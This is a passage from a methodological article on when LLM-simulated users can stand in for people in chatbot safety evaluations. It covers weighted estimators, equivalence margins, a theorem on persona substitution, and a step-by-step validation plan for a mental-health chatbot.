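*PPI++* describes the weighted estimate as always more efficient than human data alone, but this is guaranteed only for large samples. With a small sample, the developer may get the weight wrong because they have to estimate it from the same few people. For normally distributed outcomes, Mani and colleagues show that the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the simulation to help. That threshold is 0.07 with 200 people and 0.24 with 20. They also warn that using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate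 the estimate tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. The developer can avoid this by choosing the weight on one half of the pairs, applying it to the other half, and then swapping the halves.

All of these designs require paired data from people and simulated users. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani et al., 2026) notes that matching specific personas to specific people is often infeasible. Most safety evaluators invent their personas, so they have no real people to match them with. They could instead pair the data by task, giving people and simulated users the same set of problems to discuss, but the simulation then helps only to the extent that it identifies the riskier problems.

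### Equivalence needs a margin fixed in advance

Some developers will still want to show that a simulation is close enough to use without correction. A common mistake is to conclude that people and simulated users are equivalent because a test found no statistically significant difference between them, when the study may have been too small to detect even a large one.

The usual method for showing equivalence is the two one-sided tests procedure. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, so the developer needs evidence that it is smaller. The developer can conclude that the groups are equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets out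 the procedure for comparing simulated and human effects.

In these two invented studies, the margin is 5 percentage points.

| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 2,000 |
| Harm among people | 15% | 10% |
| Harm among 10,000 simulated users | 8% | 8% |
| 90% confidence interval for the difference | −2.3 to 16.3 points | 0.8 to 3.2 points |
| Significant difference | No | Yes |
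| Equivalent within 5 points | No | Yes |

In the small study, people come to harm almost twice as often as simulated users, but the difference is not statistically significant. In the large study, the difference is statistically significant but smaller than the margin.

The size of the human sample limits what a developer can show. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) point out in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* that no independent simulation can pass if the margin is below 1.645 times the standard error of the human result. With a human harm rate of 15%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires more than 138 people and a margin of 2 percentage points requires more than 862, even if the simulation is perfect.

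The equivalence margin should depend on the decision. If underestimating harm by 3 points could lead a clinic to release a chatbot it would otherwise reject, the margin must be smaller than 3 points. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead derives a margin from how much human annotators differ among themselves. That is reasonable for labeling text, but ordinary disagreement between people is unrelated to how much unnoticed harm is acceptable. Choosing the margin after seeing the results is worse, because some margin will always be wide enough for the results to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins chosen this way, but only as evidence against larger effects, and does not claim equivalence.

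Even a margin fixed in advance can make the test too easy. If a safety update lowers the harm rate among people by 1 point and the margin is 5 points, a simulator that does not react to the update will pass, given enough people in the study. Shao and colleagues looked for this problem in GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments, using a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed 58 of 156 comparisons, but a prediction of no effect would also have passed 42 of those. A simulator as noisy as GPT-4 that never responded to the experiments would have passed about 61. The 16 comparisons that GPT-4 passed and a prediction of no effect failed are much better evidence, because that same simulator would be expected to pass only 1.6 comparisons of this kind.

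Equivalence on one outcome also does not establish equivalence on another. In an experiment with 4,003 Americans, some participants read that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message hardly changed participants' intentions to speak out, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, simulating the participants, matched that result within the equivalence margin. But the message raised the human participants' estimates of other Americans' support by 0.351 standard deviations and the simulated participants' estimates by only 0.065.

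### When personas amount to a different population

Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves a result that might seem to justify replacing people without any of this evidence. In Kang's setting, a developer repeatedly submits versions of a product to a panel, receives a score for each, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Replacing the human panel with personas is then equivalent, from the developer's side, to moving the test from New York to Jakarta, if and only if two conditions hold:

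- The developer sees only the overall score, not individual answers or who gave them.
- The score depends only on the submitted version, not on who made it or how.

Under these conditions, the developer receives only a random score whose distribution depends on the version being tested. Replacing people with personas changes that distribution, just as replacing one city's residents with another's would.

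Kang gives an example in which the first condition fails. Two raters vote on each version, and the score records only whether they disagree. In one panel, each rater has a 10% probability of approving the first version, and in the other, 90%. The raters disagree 18% of the time in both panels, so the scores are indistinguishable. But a developer who sees the votes could submit a different version next depending on the panel. Safety evaluators usually break this condition on purpose by reading the conversations to find out what went wrong. They would break the second condition if they told the simulated users which company made the chatbot.

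The theorem does not require personas to react as people do. Kang says the scores need not match, since the same product can score differently in New York and Jakarta. Personas that no chatbot could harm would satisfy both conditions, as would a coin toss. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot will affect New Yorkers needs separate evidence that the personas are similar to them.

Kang also calculates how many personas a developer needs to tell two versions of a chatbot apart. If the simulated harm rates are 8% and 10%, the developer needs roughly 2,400 personas per version to keep the chance of reversing their order below 5%. But the order among personas may differ from the order among real people.

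### A validation sequence for a mental-health chatbot

Suppose the clinics in the worked example will offer their chatbot only if they can show that fewer than 10% of sessions end with a patient planning to follow unsuitable advice. They could proceed in the following order to find as many problems as possible before patients use the chatbot.

1. Fix the claim. The developer writes down the population, the definition of harm, the 10% limit and the number of patients the clinics can recruit. The evaluation stops if clinicians who read the same sample conversations cannot agree on which advice is unsuitable, or if there are too few patients to test the limit. With 200 patients and no simulation, at most 12 could come to harm.

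2. Compare questionnaire answers. The developer checks the simulated patients' item-level answers against the intake forms, using invariance tests and matched-total comparisons. If the simulated patients report nearly every symptom and real patients do not, the developer has to rebuild them from real symptom profiles before continuing.

3. Sabotage the chatbot and the simulator. One version of the chatbot gives bad advice bluntly and another does so warmly and persuasively. If simulated patients come to harm no more often with these than with the normal version, the developer should abandon the simulator. The developer also tells some simulated patients to accept everything. If they pass the developer's realism checks, those checks are too weak to rely on.

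4. Search for failures. Simulated patients put pressure on the chatbot, and clinicians read the worst conversations. A single serious failure that they consider plausible, such as encouragement of self-harm, sends the chatbot back for repair. The developer then repeats the search with new scenarios, since the repair may work only for the old ones.

5. Run a small supervised pilot. About 20 patients use the chatbot while a clinician watches and can step in. Any serious harm ends the pilot. If patients run into a kind of failure that the simulated patients never produced, the developer returns to the previous step.

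6. Collect the paired sample. A random 200 patients use the chatbot under supervision, and the developer compares them with simulated patients built from their intake forms. If the outcomes are almost uncorrelated, the developer drops the simulation and analyzes the patients' results alone. Otherwise the developer calculates the weighted estimate. The clinics do not release the chatbot if the upper end of its 90% confidence interval is above 10%. In the worked example that upper end is 18.6%, so the chatbot fails, although the uncorrected simulation put the harm rate at 8%.

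7. Repeat the comparison after every major update to the chatbot or to the model that plays the patients. In the worked example, people's harm rate was 6 points above the simulated one. If a new paired sample cannot show that this gap has stayed within a margin fixed in advance, the developer must stop using the old correction and estimate a new one.
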